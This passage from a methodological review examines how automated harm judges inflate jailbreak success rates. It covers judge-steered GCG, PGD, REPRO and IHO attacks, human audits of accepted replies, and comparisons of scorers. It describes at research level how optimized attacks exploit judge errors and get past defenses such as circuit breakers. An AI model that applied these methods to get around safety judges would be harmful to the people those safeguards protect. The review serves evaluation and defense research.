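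In the GCG version, the main Llama 2 judge supplies the reward. The search also keeps the reply that this judge has rated most harmful so far, if its reward is at least 0.2, and tries to make the target model more likely to produce it. When the search ends, it returns the version of the prompt that did best on a measure based on the judge's scores. The same judge's ratings then determine the ASR. If the judge mistakes a harmless reply for a harmful one, the search can steer toward that reply. In a test on Llama 3 8B, adding the judge-selected reply to the objective raised the ASR from 34% to 56%, and the full method reached 73%. Either more harmful replies or more judge errors could produce such a rise.

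The judge sees the original request and the reply but not the text that the attack added, which limits the damage. The attack can therefore influence the judge only through what the target model writes, not directly through the prompt as Wichers and colleagues' attack on LaMDA could.

The PGD version uses HarmBench's second classifier, the Mistral judge, as its objective, and the Llama 2 judge grades the results. Geisler and colleagues chose the smaller judge to save computer memory, not to test for overfitting. The Llama 2 judge gave these success rates on HarmBench's 200 standard behaviors:

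| Target model | GCG, old objective | GCG, judge reward | PGD, old objective | PGD, judge reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |
| Average | 55% | 80% | 54% | 70% |

The average gain was 25 percentage points when the same judge supplied the reward and scored the results, and 16 points when a different judge supplied the reward. The two attacks started from almost the same average, so the nine-point difference might be inflation from circular scoring.

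### Why the comparison is only a partial experiment

GCG and PGD differ in much more than their judge. GCG takes 500 steps, tests hundreds of small changes at each, and adds text after the request. PGD takes 5,000 steps with one change each and adds text before and after the request. PGD may be worse at exploiting the new objective on some targets. On Llama 2 7B, PGD's gain was only six points even when graded by the Mistral judge that steered it, so the small gain there can't be due to a stricter second grader.

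An appendix to the paper contains a better comparison, because it gives both judges' verdicts on PGD. During the attack, the Mistral judge read only the first 128 tokens of each reply (a token is a word or part of one), while the published results use 512. Averaged over the five target models, the rates are:

| Judge and length of reply | Old objective | Judge reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral judge (steered the attack), 128 tokens | 56.2% | 74.4% | 18.2 points |
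| Llama 2 judge, 128 tokens | 53.2% | 61.8% | 8.6 points |
| Llama 2 judge, 512 tokens | 54.2% | 70.2% | 16.0 points |

With the old objective, which used neither judge, the two judges' averages differed by three points at 128 tokens. When the Mistral judge steered the attack, they differed by almost 13 points. At equal length, the gain measured by the Llama 2 judge was less than half the gain measured by the Mistral judge. The largest gap was on Gemma 1.1 2B, where the ASR was 96% according to the Mistral judge and 70% according to the Llama 2 judge. Overfitting to the steering judge would produce this pattern.

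Much of the missing gain returned when the Llama 2 judge graded 512 tokens. One explanation is that the Mistral judge accepted replies that had only begun to comply but later became harmful, so its verdicts would have been premature but correct. Another is that a longer reply to an optimized prompt gives the Llama 2 judge more chances to make a mistake. The success rate for the old objective barely changed with length, so the extra tokens mattered mainly for the replies that the Mistral judge had helped to select. People would have to read the long replies to tell which explanation is right.

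Geisler and colleagues describe GCG's results as generalizing almost perfectly from the attack to the evaluation, with average success rates of 81% at 128 tokens and 80% at 512. But both rates come from the Llama 2 judge, so their similarity shows that its verdict seldom changes when the reply gets longer. If the judge made the same error at both lengths, that would also count as generalization.

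The choice of judge also affects the paper's runtime comparison, which scores PGD with the Mistral judge. PGD looks particularly strong there on Gemma 1.1 2B, the target where the two judges disagreed most.

A clean experiment would run one attack twice, with a different judge steering each time, and have both judges grade all the replies at the same length. Even that experiment would miss many of the errors the judges share, because the Mistral judge was trained on half of the Llama 2 judge's training data.

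### A defended model and a sample of the outputs

The attack's most striking result is against a version of Llama 3 8B protected by circuit breakers, a defense that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful output. GCG's ASR on this model was 2% with the old objective and 23% with the judge reward. The abstract reports a rise from 2% to 50%, but the 50% is for a variant that starts from the undefended model's harmful replies. It also covers only behaviors on which the attack had already succeeded against the undefended model. These were about 73% of all behaviors, so the confirmed successes come to roughly 36% of the total. The judge helped choose these behaviors and starting replies, and it also rewarded and graded the attack.

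Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's flaws affect their objective, but say they "do not observe systematic issues". To support this, they print seven randomly chosen successes for each of the five undefended models. Many of these replies are plainly harmful and differ from the fixed phrases that earlier attacks aimed for. The sample is good evidence that the attack doesn't succeed merely by producing gibberish that fools the judge.

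A sample of 35 replies is too small to rule out a moderate error rate. Even if all 35 were harmful, up to about 8% of the accepted replies could still be false positives at 95% confidence. It is also debatable whether some of the 35 are harmful. When asked how to download pirated files without getting caught, Gemma 1.1 2B advised the user to choose legal content and avoid copyrighted material. The paper prints only the first six lines of each reply, so the rest of that reply may have been worse.

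The printed successes against the circuit-breaker model are weaker. Geisler and colleagues note that this model often starts to stutter partway through a reply. In one example, it refuses in mock Scots, offers some general instructions instead, and ends in repeated syllables. HarmBench's own criteria exclude vague or minimal instances of a behavior, so a careful reader could reject this one. In such cases, the circuit breakers may have worked as intended and the judge may have counted a disrupted reply as a success. Other researchers have since had people label outputs from this attack, which is a better test than reading a few dozen samples.

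### Changing one judge at a time

*TROJail* (2025) comes closer to the missing experiment. It trains an attacker for multi-turn conversations, normally with the HarmBench classifier as both reward and grader, and also trains a version with Llama Guard 3 as the reward. The ASR was 84.5% with the HarmBench reward and 68.5% with the Llama Guard 3 reward. On two other benchmarks, the difference was about 10 points.

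An attack thus scored higher when its reward came from the judge that would grade it. Overfitting could explain this, but so could a better reward. Llama Guard checks whether a reply is unsafe, whereas the HarmBench classifier checks whether it carries out the request, so an attacker learns more from the HarmBench classifier about how to get a request fulfilled. Having Llama Guard grade both attackers would help to separate these explanations. If the attacker trained on Llama Guard then scored higher, each attacker would have an advantage with its own judge. *TROJail* reports that the standard version's success rates were also high when Qwen3Guard, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro graded it, so most of its success probably isn't specific to the HarmBench classifier.

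HarmBench's classifier can also serve as the held-out judge, as its designers intended. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* optimizes an attack against a judge from another benchmark, StrongREJECT. To test for overfitting to that judge, it uses HarmBench's judge to grade the optimized attack and a baseline attack on behaviors left out of the optimization. With 512 samples per behavior, the average success rate over eight targets was 60% for the baseline and 70% for the optimized attack. The gain ranged from zero on Llama 3 8B to 25 points on one of the defended models. At least part of what the attack learned from StrongREJECT's judge therefore carried over to HarmBench's judge. However, taking so many samples per behavior gave HarmBench's judge many chances to mistake a harmless response for a success under either attack.

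### A search that stops only when the judge accepts

The GCG attack runs for a fixed number of steps and has one reply graded per behavior, so the judge can still reject the final result. REPRO, which Alotaibi and Ahmed published in October 2026, starts with 24 candidate prompts for a behavior and produces new ones until its judge, Qwen3-8B, accepts a reply. It can also give up after repeated restarts without progress or at a limit on the number of rounds, but in the main experiments it nearly always ended with an acceptance. REPRO reached an ASR of 100% on all 36 target models on AdvBench, and on every model tested on HarmBench and JailbreakBench.

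Retrying after every rejection and stopping at the first acceptance pushes the ASR toward 100% almost regardless of the target. The earlier calculation for false successes applies to all acceptances, right or wrong. If tries are independent, any nonzero chance of acceptance grows toward certainty as the tries add up. If the judge accepts one reply in 500, a search with 20 tries, about PAIR's budget, succeeds 4% of the time, and one with 2,100 tries succeeds 98.5% of the time. With enough tries, the ASR becomes the share of behaviors for which the judge would ever accept a reply. Steering the search raises the judge's acceptance rate along the way, so the ASR reaches that level in fewer tries.

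The number of tries in such a search is therefore more informative about the target than the final success rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed kept query records for 211 behaviors on a handful of targets. The median was 24 replies, so for more than half of these behaviors the judge accepted something from the first batch. The mean was 161 replies, and the longest search took 5,589. Rare judge errors have fewer chances to occur in the first batch than over thousands of replies, but a judge that often errs on a certain type of reply could still accept a harmless one that early.

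In an experiment limited to 100 rounds, or about 2,100 replies, the success rate depended little on the quality of the search. On 50 JailbreakBench behaviors, the full method reached 100% on GPT-4o-mini and 98% on Llama 3.3 70B, and versions with one major component removed still reached between 88% and 100%. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the 2% shortfall on Llama to the limit, because the main evaluation had no such limit and reached 100% on the same model. But that evaluation also used different behaviors and could start from attacks that had worked before.

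Reusing those earlier attacks can also spread errors. REPRO stores successful attacks and includes up to eight of them in the first 24 candidates for a new behavior. It also carries its record of effective strategies from one target to the next. If an attack succeeded because the judge misread a harmless reply, later searches may reuse it and trigger the same mistake. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that the 36 results are not independent because of this shared history. The paper's 95% confidence intervals, such as 92.9% to 100% for 50 successes out of 50, account only for the choice of behaviors, not for errors by the judge.

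### How far REPRO's checks go

Alotaibi and Ahmed checked the judge in two ways. They first rescored the successful attacks on JailbreakBench and HarmBench using each benchmark's published grading instructions, but not the grader model it specifies, and the ASR stayed at 100%. REPRO's 100% on HarmBench therefore did not come from HarmBench's classifier, although the paper lists it beside results for other attacks that did.

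For the second check, they gave 365 stored replies to GPT-4 and to Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The replies came from five of the 36 target models, with 33 from each on AdvBench and another 200 from GPT-4o-mini on JailbreakBench. All three judges agreed on 80% of the replies. Agreement was lowest, at 61%, for a version of Grok 4.1, which matters because it is one of the newer models that the headline claim is based on.

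Of the 237 replies that Qwen3-8B had accepted, Mistral Small rejected 23 (10%) and GPT-4 rejected 54 (23%). Changing the model thus revealed dozens of possible errors, whereas changing the instructions had revealed none, though the two checks used partly different sets of replies. One would expect this if the judge's mistakes come more from the model than from the wording of its task.

Alotaibi and Ahmed rest much of their defense on the direction of these disagreements. They argue that either replacement judge would have raised the ASR, which assumes that Qwen3-8B was the stricter judge. Their own table contradicts that assumption, and their sampling plan supports the table. They aimed for a sample with 70% accepted replies, and in the table Qwen3-8B accepted 237 of 365, or 65%. If the table's labels were reversed, it would have accepted only 35%. Qwen3-8B was therefore probably the most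 lenient of the three judges, so the cross-check strengthens the concern about false positives that it was meant to address.

Replacing the 100% with 77% would still be wrong, because GPT-4's rejections may include mistakes and the sample was not designed to represent all 36 models. If GPT-4 had been the judge during the search, REPRO would have continued after each GPT-4 rejection and would probably have found replies that GPT-4 accepted. The stopping rule would then have pushed the ASR back toward 100%, and the ASR would have reflected GPT-4's errors instead of Qwen3-8B's.

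Alotaibi and Ahmed do not report the false-discovery rate, the share of accepted replies that are not really harmful (one minus precision). They concede that rescoring accepted attacks with other instructions "cannot bound the false-discovery rate" of a search steered by the judge under test. They call for a judge kept out of the search and human labels on the same sample of successes, and ask readers to treat every ASR in the paper as specific to its judge until someone has done this.

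## Human audits of outputs from optimized attacks

Researchers have collected the kind of human labels that Alotaibi and Ahmed call for, but on other attacks. For *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes and colleagues read every reply flagged by their judge, GPT-4o with HarmBench's grading instructions. Some false positives only restated the request, some were too short to help anyone, and some were in a different language and nearly always short as well. In others, the model was trying to decode the scrambled request instead of answering it. The researchers wrote filters for these patterns, so that a flagged reply ended the search only if it had more than 50 words, differed from the request by more than eight words and contained none of the phrases typical of decoding.

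The hand-checked success rates still depend on what the readers counted as harm. Hughes and colleagues counted any reply with information relevant to the harmful request, even if it was incomplete. They printed ten successes, not hand-picked, from a protected model called Cygnet. In one, Cygnet was asked for a plan to get a building's floor plan without permission and wrote a generic script for downloading a file from a made-up web page. A reader who counted only usable help would reject that reply. Humans checked the 67% success rate on Cygnet, but stricter readers would probably have arrived at a lower one.

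### A larger audit of accepted replies

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues carried out a much larger audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They picked 100 HarmBench behaviors at random and attacked four open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose five attacks that involve a judge to different degrees: direct prompting, which sends the unaltered request repeatedly; GCG; GCG-REINFORCE, Geisler and colleagues' judge-steered version of GCG; Best-of-N; and PAIR.

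The StrongREJECT judge, which rates replies from 0 to 1, scored all the outputs, and people labeled only those that scored above 0.5. Labeling rejected outputs as well would have used up the budget on obvious refusals, because Best-of-N alone makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. The labelers saw the original request and the reply, and rated the reply on a five-point scale:

| Rating | Meaning | Counted as |
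|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explicit refusal | Harmless |
| 2 | Evasion or indirect refusal | Harmless |
| 3 | Partial compliance with major caveats | Harmful |
| 4 | Compliance with reservations | Harmful |
| 5 | Full compliance | Harmful |

The researchers labeled 2,370 replies themselves and hired workers through the company Labelbox to label another 4,272. The workers first had to pass a quiz of ten examples. The researchers reviewed 90 of the workers' labels and agreed with 95% of those labels on whether the reply was harmful.

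Schwinn and colleagues report 1,437 harmful replies (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%). The percentages must be swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. According to the paper, the number of replies also falls from each rating to the next, so the two harmless ratings must cover at least 40% of the sample, not 22%.

StrongREJECT was therefore wrong about 78% of the replies it had accepted, even though the labelers used a standard that favored the attacker. They judged whether the model was trying to comply, not whether its help would work, so code that doesn't run could still count as harmful. A standard that required working help would have confirmed even fewer replies. The 22% that labelers confirmed is not StrongREJECT's precision for any particular published success rate, because the researchers partly chose the mix of attacks and models in the sample.

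### How four other judges did on the same replies

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on these replies: HarmBench's main classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. They drew a sample of 2,746 replies, half harmful and half harmless for each pairing of attack and model, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Average accuracy was only slightly higher. On replies to direct prompting, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time for the 27B Gemma model.

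A badly chosen cut-off could cause such results, so the researchers also calculated the AUROC (area under the ROC curve), which doesn't depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful reply higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 on GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 on plain GCG.

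The attack that optimizes a judge's score has the lowest value, which fits the idea that such attacks exploit judges. But with about 137 balanced replies per pairing of attack and model, each value has a margin of error of roughly 0.1, so the 0.48 is indistinguishable from guessing and the difference between the two attacks is only suggestive. Direct prompting doesn't optimize anything, but it was also among the hardest attacks to judge on this model because StrongREJECT had selected its replies from many attempts. Selection alone can therefore produce a difficult set.

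The division between attacks that use a judge and attacks that don't is inexact. Schwinn and colleagues describe PAIR as refining its prompts with feedback from a safety judge, but then group it with direct prompting and GCG as independent of judge feedback. PAIR's attacker normally sees a judge's ratings, so its results can't serve as a baseline for replies from a search that no judge has influenced.

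### Why judges look worse on accepted replies

Labeling only the replies that StrongREJECT accepted makes the other judges look much worse than they would on all outputs. In an invented example, an attack produces 10,000 replies, of which 200 are harmful. The first judge accepts 180 harmful replies and 640 harmless ones, so 22% of the replies it accepts are harmful, as in the audit. A second judge rejects everything the first rejected, and accepts 162 of the 180 harmful replies and 512 of the 640 harmless ones. The second judge therefore wrongly accepts 80% of the harmless replies in the labeled set, but only about 5% of the harmless replies among all outputs.

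| Replies used to test the second judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 94.5% |
| A sample of all replies, half of them harmful | 88% |
| A sample of accepted replies, half of them harmful | 55% |

Balancing lowers the accuracy a little because it removes most of the easy refusals. Restricting the test to accepted replies lowers it far more, because one judge has already misclassified every harmless reply left in the sample. This restriction also lowers AUROC, even though AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of harmful replies. The claim that judges perform little better than a coin flip therefore applies to replies that another judge has accepted, not to model outputs in general.

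A judge used to regrade an attack's successes should be tested on the replies that the first judge accepted. In the example, the second judge confirms 674 of the 820 accepted replies, and only 24% of those 674 are harmful, compared with 22% of all 820. A judge that is right 94.5% of the time overall can therefore be nearly useless for checking the replies another judge accepted. If its AUROC on those replies is 0.5, regrading with it doesn't improve precision at all.

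### Panels of judges

A panel might be expected to correct its members' mistakes. To test this, Schwinn and colleagues defined a concordance score. If a fraction $p$ of the judges call a reply harmful, the score is

$$S = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With four judges, the agreement score is 1 when they all agree, 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. The researchers averaged this score for each of the 100 behaviors and compared it with the judges' accuracy. Agreement did not reliably predict accuracy, and on several behaviors the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. The average of the four judges' scores didn't clearly correlate with the human ratings either.

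The judges also tended to err on the same replies. On 971 of the 2,746 balanced replies (35%), at most one of the four judges was right. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on about a quarter of the replies. When the other three judges were all wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%. Schwinn and colleagues released the 971 replies as a dataset called JudgeStressTest so that developers can test new judges on hard cases.

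A second dataset, ReliableBench, contains the 41 behaviors on which the judges were most accurate. Average accuracy on these is 70%, compared with 57% for all 100 behaviors (a figure caption says 53%). The researchers used the same human labels to choose the behaviors and to measure the gain. Each behavior had only 27 to 66 labels on average, depending on the sample, so some behaviors will look easy to judge by chance, and this accounts for part of the gain. ReliableBench also leaves out the behaviors that are hardest to judge, and a model could be unsafe on those.

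The four judges in this audit are fairly old and small, but newer ensembles also have problems. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses the best-balanced of several ensembles that its developers tested. That ensemble flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones, partly because the developers tuned it to miss as few hazards as possible. If these error rates applied to every system, a system that never gave a hazardous response would have a reported hazard rate of 38%, and one that gave them 20% of the time would have a reported rate of 47%. The developers warn against reading the rates as precise estimates and grade each system relative to a fixed reference, which is meant to cancel part of the shared error. That helps only if the ensemble errs about equally often on every system, and in Schwinn and colleagues' audit, judge accuracy varied with the combination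 of attack and model.

The MLCommons developers report that trained human annotators also had more trouble with responses to adversarial prompts, especially responses written in code or as a story. Disagreement among the annotators limits how well any ensemble can match their labels.

A stricter voting rule reduces false positives, but researchers can't measure the reduction from the judges' votes alone. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) uses a fast scorer to guide the search, then has five recent models from different companies regrade each candidate success, at least four of which must call it harmful. The study had previously used a panel of three, but one member confirmed 99% to 100% of the flagged replies, so its vote added almost nothing. The new judges are more similar in strictness, but to learn whether they also make the same mistakes, researchers would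 need human labels for the replies that at least four of them called harmful.

### Harm over the course of an attack

If a search increasingly exploits a judge, the replies the judge accepts should become less harmful. Schwinn and colleagues found that human-rated harm stayed roughly flat over the course of several attacks. The judges' scores did not rise consistently either, and the replies did not become easier to judge. The researchers suggest that the attacks may be optimizing for noise in the judges' scores instead of harm.

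We would also expect flat ratings among accepted replies if the attack works. Suppose the judge accepts 2% of replies early in a search and 20% later, and 22% of the accepted replies are harmful at both points. The share of all replies that are harmful then rises from 0.44% to 4.4%. Because the researchers labeled only accepted replies, their ratings would stay flat despite this tenfold increase. They partly recognize this in their appendix, where they write that the StrongREJECT filter probably explains why harm was already fairly high at the start. They favor the explanation that attacks break down a model's refusals without making its answers more harmful.

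The flat line is therefore weak evidence that optimization achieves nothing. It is somewhat better evidence that precision does not collapse as these particular attacks proceed, since a collapse would have lowered the human ratings.

The evidence of inflated success rates is stronger. When Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, several rates dropped sharply. In one comparison, Best-of-N fell from the most successful attack to the least. This doesn't invalidate the hand-checked rates that Hughes and colleagues published for Best-of-N, but anyone who ran the attack with only an automated judge could have ranked it first by mistake.

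Best-of-N's last-place ranking may also understate its effectiveness. Multiplying by precision gives the chance that one accepted reply is harmful, but a search with thousands of attempts may produce many accepted replies for the same behavior. At 22% precision, a single accepted reply is probably a false alarm, but ten accepted replies with independent errors would include at least one harmful reply 91% of the time. Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise collecting several accepted replies per behavior, although this helps less when all the replies repeat the same mistake.

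### An attack trained on a judge's score

Schwinn and colleagues' audit left out models with special defenses and didn't compare an attacker before and after training. A smaller audit by Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, covers both. Their attacker is a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in blanks instead of working from left to right. The attack is called Inpainting when the model gets no further training and Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO) when it does. In IHO, the attacker writes many prompts, StrongREJECT scores the target model's replies, and training makes the attacker favor prompts like those that drew high-scoring replies. The cycle repeats six times.

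Limbach and colleagues knew the attacker might learn to exploit the judge, and they tried several judges before choosing StrongREJECT. Aegis classified empty replies as successes. Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 gave high scores to the toxic gibberish that the circuit-breaker model produces when its defense works. StrongREJECT gave such replies low scores, and the incoherent replies largely disappeared during training. IHO's remaining false positives are therefore likely to be fluent, so detecting them takes more careful reading.

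They also raised the threshold for success from 0.5 to 0.8, because Schwinn and colleagues' results suggested that this would reduce false positives. At 0.5, IHO succeeded on 98% to 100% of the 60 behaviors used for training for all eight target models, so undefended and heavily defended models scored almost the same. At 0.8, its success rates on those behaviors ranged from 35% to 88%.

IHO's training raised attack success rates on the 40 held-out behaviors by an average of 10 percentage points as measured by HarmBench's classifier, and by 33 points as measured by StrongREJECT, which had guided the training. For the circuit-breaker model, the gains were 10 and 47 points respectively. Overfitting to StrongREJECT could explain the difference, but HarmBench's classifier also gave Inpainting much higher rates to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

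To find out how many of the successes were real, one of the researchers labeled accepted replies from Inpainting, IHO and a competing trained attacker, JR1. The targets were a Qwen model, the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B, and GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model behind its provider's own content filter. The researcher labeled 100 replies for each pair of attack and target, or all of them if there were fewer, without knowing which attack or target a reply came from.

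The clearest result is for Inpainting on the circuit-breaker model, where the researcher labeled all 65 accepted replies. The success rate was 36.7% (22 of the 60 training behaviors) by StrongREJECT and 11.7% (7 of 60) by the human labels, so the judge's rate was about three times too high even with the stricter threshold. StrongREJECT was used here only to select replies, not as an optimization target. But the replies came from repeated attempts on a model that rarely gave harmful ones, and false positives matter most under those conditions.

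For the other pairings, Limbach and colleagues estimated the judge's precision from the labeled sample and used it to correct the success rate. The corrected rates were lower, especially on the circuit-breaker model, but IHO stayed clearly ahead of Inpainting. On GLM-5.3-Flash, the version of IHO trained on that model had a StrongREJECT success rate of 85%, compared with 27.5% for Inpainting, and its rate remained high after correction. Training on an unreliable score made the attack better at eliciting replies that a person considered harmful.

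The size of that improvement is less certain than its direction. The correction assumes that a behavior with many accepted replies probably has at least one that is truly harmful. IHO is good at producing accepted replies, so this assumption favors it. If all the accepted replies for a behavior share one error, the corrected rate is too high. The researchers would avoid this problem if they counted only behaviors with a reply that the labeler confirmed as harmful, as they did for Inpainting on the circuit-breaker model.

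IHO had a 62% success rate under StrongREJECT on the training behaviors of the circuit-breaker model. As a rough estimate, if a person confirmed IHO's successes at the same rate as Inpainting's, 7 in 22, IHO would succeed on about 20% of behaviors, or 12 of 60, compared with 7 of 60 for Inpainting. IHO would still be ahead, but chance could explain the difference. One person, who helped develop the attack, assigned all the labels. Blinding reduces the risk of bias, but a second labeler would help.

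Training against StrongREJECT didn't always help. When Limbach and colleagues trained a version of PAIR in the same way on the circuit-breaker model, its average score on the training behaviors rose from 0.07 to 0.31, but its success rate at the 0.8 threshold fell. They suspect the attacker had learned to make milder requests, which the target model granted more often.

### Audits that found few false successes

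Human audits of other attacks have found much higher precision:

| Audit | Replies that people labeled | Confirmed as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Only those accepted by StrongREJECT at 0.5 | 22% of accepted replies |
| Limbach and colleagues, Inpainting on the circuit-breaker model | All those accepted by StrongREJECT at 0.8 | 7 of 22 behaviors |
| *ATTCK-R* | A random sample of conversations | 87% of accepted conversations |

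The judge in *ATTCK-R* both steered the attack and graded it, yet its precision was about four times that of StrongREJECT in Schwinn and colleagues' audit. The two judges could still be equally accurate if the attacks they graded succeeded at very different rates. *ATTCK-R* drew 300 conversations at random from eight pairings of attacker and target, regardless of the judge's verdict, and nearly half of the labeled conversations were harmful. It estimates that the judge has a false positive rate of 12% and a miss rate of 15%. With those error rates, the judge's precision would be only about 23% if 4% of conversations were harmful.

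For the same reason, the margin of error that *ATTCK-R* gives for its success rates, ±2.5 percentage points, is too narrow for well-defended models. The judge's false alarms and misses almost canceled out in the labeled sample, but if the true success rate were 5%, a judge with the paper's estimated error rates would report about 16%.

The choice of judge also mattered. In the team's comparison, GPT-OSS-20B reached an F1 score of 86%, GPT-4o-mini 66% and Qwen3-8B 62%. Alotaibi and Ahmed used Qwen3-8B to steer and grade REPRO. Its low score here is for long conversations under different instructions, so it can't be applied directly to REPRO's success rates, but it is another reason to doubt them.

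A human audit can also raise a success rate. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one annotator labeled 618 responses without seeing the automated grader's verdicts and judged 494 of them successful attacks, compared with the grader's 402. Against the annotator's labels, the grader had 85% precision but only 69% recall. Human labels were available for 584 of the 2,400 responses from a genetic search, which evolves prompts over many rounds. Replacing the grader's verdicts with these labels turned 153 failures into successes and 60 successes into failures, raising the attack's success rate by up to 6 percentage points, depending on the safeguard.

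Unlike the two audits of StrongREJECT, this one included responses that the grader had not accepted, so it could find harm the grader had missed. For 538 of the 618 responses, the grader's repeated judgments disagreed or it gave no verdict. The other 80 were drawn at random from responses on which its judgments agreed, and the annotator disagreed with the grader on 17 of them. The audit therefore shows what happens to uncertain cases better than it estimates the grader's overall error.

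### Inflation and real gains in the same attack

These audits give strong evidence that a judge can greatly overstate an attack's success when harmful replies are rare, but much weaker evidence that steering adds to the error. Inpainting's threefold inflation arose before any training on the judge's score, and direct prompting produced some of the hardest replies to judge in Schwinn and colleagues' audit. To measure what steering adds, researchers would have to compare precision before and after training on the same target, with a fixed number of attempts.

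An attack can improve even when its reported success rate is inflated. If training raises the judge's acceptance rate from 5% to 40% while precision falls from 60% to 30%, the share of replies that are both accepted and harmful still rises from 3% to 12%. The measured gain would be eightfold, while the real gain would be fourfold. For a developer, that fourfold gain would still be a real weakness in the model, even though the published success rate would be more than three times too high. IHO's results are consistent with this pattern, although the human labels don't yet establish whether its precision fell during training.

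## How scorers perform on outputs they did not select

To measure how much error a search adds when a scorer guides it, researchers need to know how often scorers err on outputs they did not help select. Several studies from 2026 compared scorers with human labels under roughly those conditions. The scorers' error rates vary widely, and some scorers did badly even when no search was exploiting their mistakes.

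### Eight scorers on the same replies

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, sent all 520 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and ran eight scorers on the replies. One of their two attacks was GCG with its original objective, which used none of the scorers. Each request got one reply, so there were no candidates for a scorer to choose from. The first author labeled all 1,040 GCG replies without seeing the scorers' results and counted 48 successes (4.2% on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3).

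The scorers' own success rates ran from 1.9% to 7.7%. In the table, precision follows from the counts of errors, and kappa measures agreement with the human labels beyond what chance would produce (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance):

| Scorer | ASR, Llama 2 | ASR, Llama 3 | Successes missed (of 48) | False positives (of 992) | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 60% | 0.69 |
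| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 69% | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 82% | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 22% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, rating, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 67% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 76% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, rating, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 63% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 83% | 0.81 |

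OpenAI Moderation, a content filter, classified 92% of the replies correctly, but only 13 of the 58 it marked as successes were real, a precision of 22%. StrongREJECT had the same precision in the audit by Schwinn and colleagues, which covered heavily searched outputs. Because OpenAI Moderation was not used to select the replies it scored, precision this low does not prove that an attack exploited the scorer.

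GPT-4o's ratings without criteria gave an overall ASR of 4.6%, the same as the human ratings. But a third of the outputs it counted as successes were false positives. The two rates matched only because it had 16 false positives and 16 misses, so a matching ASR is weak evidence that a scorer works.

All eight scorers agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, rejecting 918 and accepting 10. The other 112, on which they disagreed, contained 39 of the 48 successes. The published counts imply that the best GPT-4o judge's accuracy drops from 98% on all the replies to between 86% and 91% on those 112, and that OpenAI Moderation's drops from 92% to about a third. A scorer's accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many obvious refusals the test includes.

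The choice of scorer could also change which model looked weaker. The HarmBench classifier put Llama 2's ASR at more than twice Llama 3's, while OpenAI Moderation put Llama 3's at more than twice Llama 2's. The human labels show almost no difference. The HarmBench classifier had missed 16 of the 26 successes on Llama 3, nearly all of them replies to requests for misinformation such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation had flagged 34 harmless Llama 3 replies, and 32 of these contained no stock phrase of compliance to mislead it; they were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. (Only the OpenAI Moderation difference stayed statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.)

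Conclusions about larger differences between attacks depended less on the choice of scorer. The second attack altered the model's internal processing to suppress refusals, and its ASR was between 66% and 97% depending on the scorer and model. Every scorer gave it a much higher ASR than GCG.

Wan and colleagues also tried a classifier for toxic language, which flagged three of the 1,040 replies and none of the 48 successes. Harmful instructions often contain no toxic wording, so a toxicity classifier can fail on a jailbreak benchmark even if it detects toxic language well.

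### Different definitions and plain mistakes

When two scorers disagree, one may be wrong, or they may be measuring different things. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish measurement error, where a scorer misapplies the chosen definition of success, from a conceptual gap, where the definition itself doesn't fit what people mean by harm. In their deliberately absurd example, a reply counts as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus". A scorer could apply that definition perfectly and still produce a useless ASR.

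Wan and colleagues found both kinds of disagreement. In one case, Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the best GPT-4o judge treated it as parody. Reasonable people could side with either pair. But flagging a refusal because it mentions a bomb, as OpenAI Moderation did, is a mistake under any sensible definition. The tool was given only the reply, not the request that the model was refusing.

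A third source of disagreement is the cut-off at which a rating counts as a success. With GPT-4o's five-point ratings, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%. Counting only the top score, as some published studies do, gave 1.3% from the same ratings.

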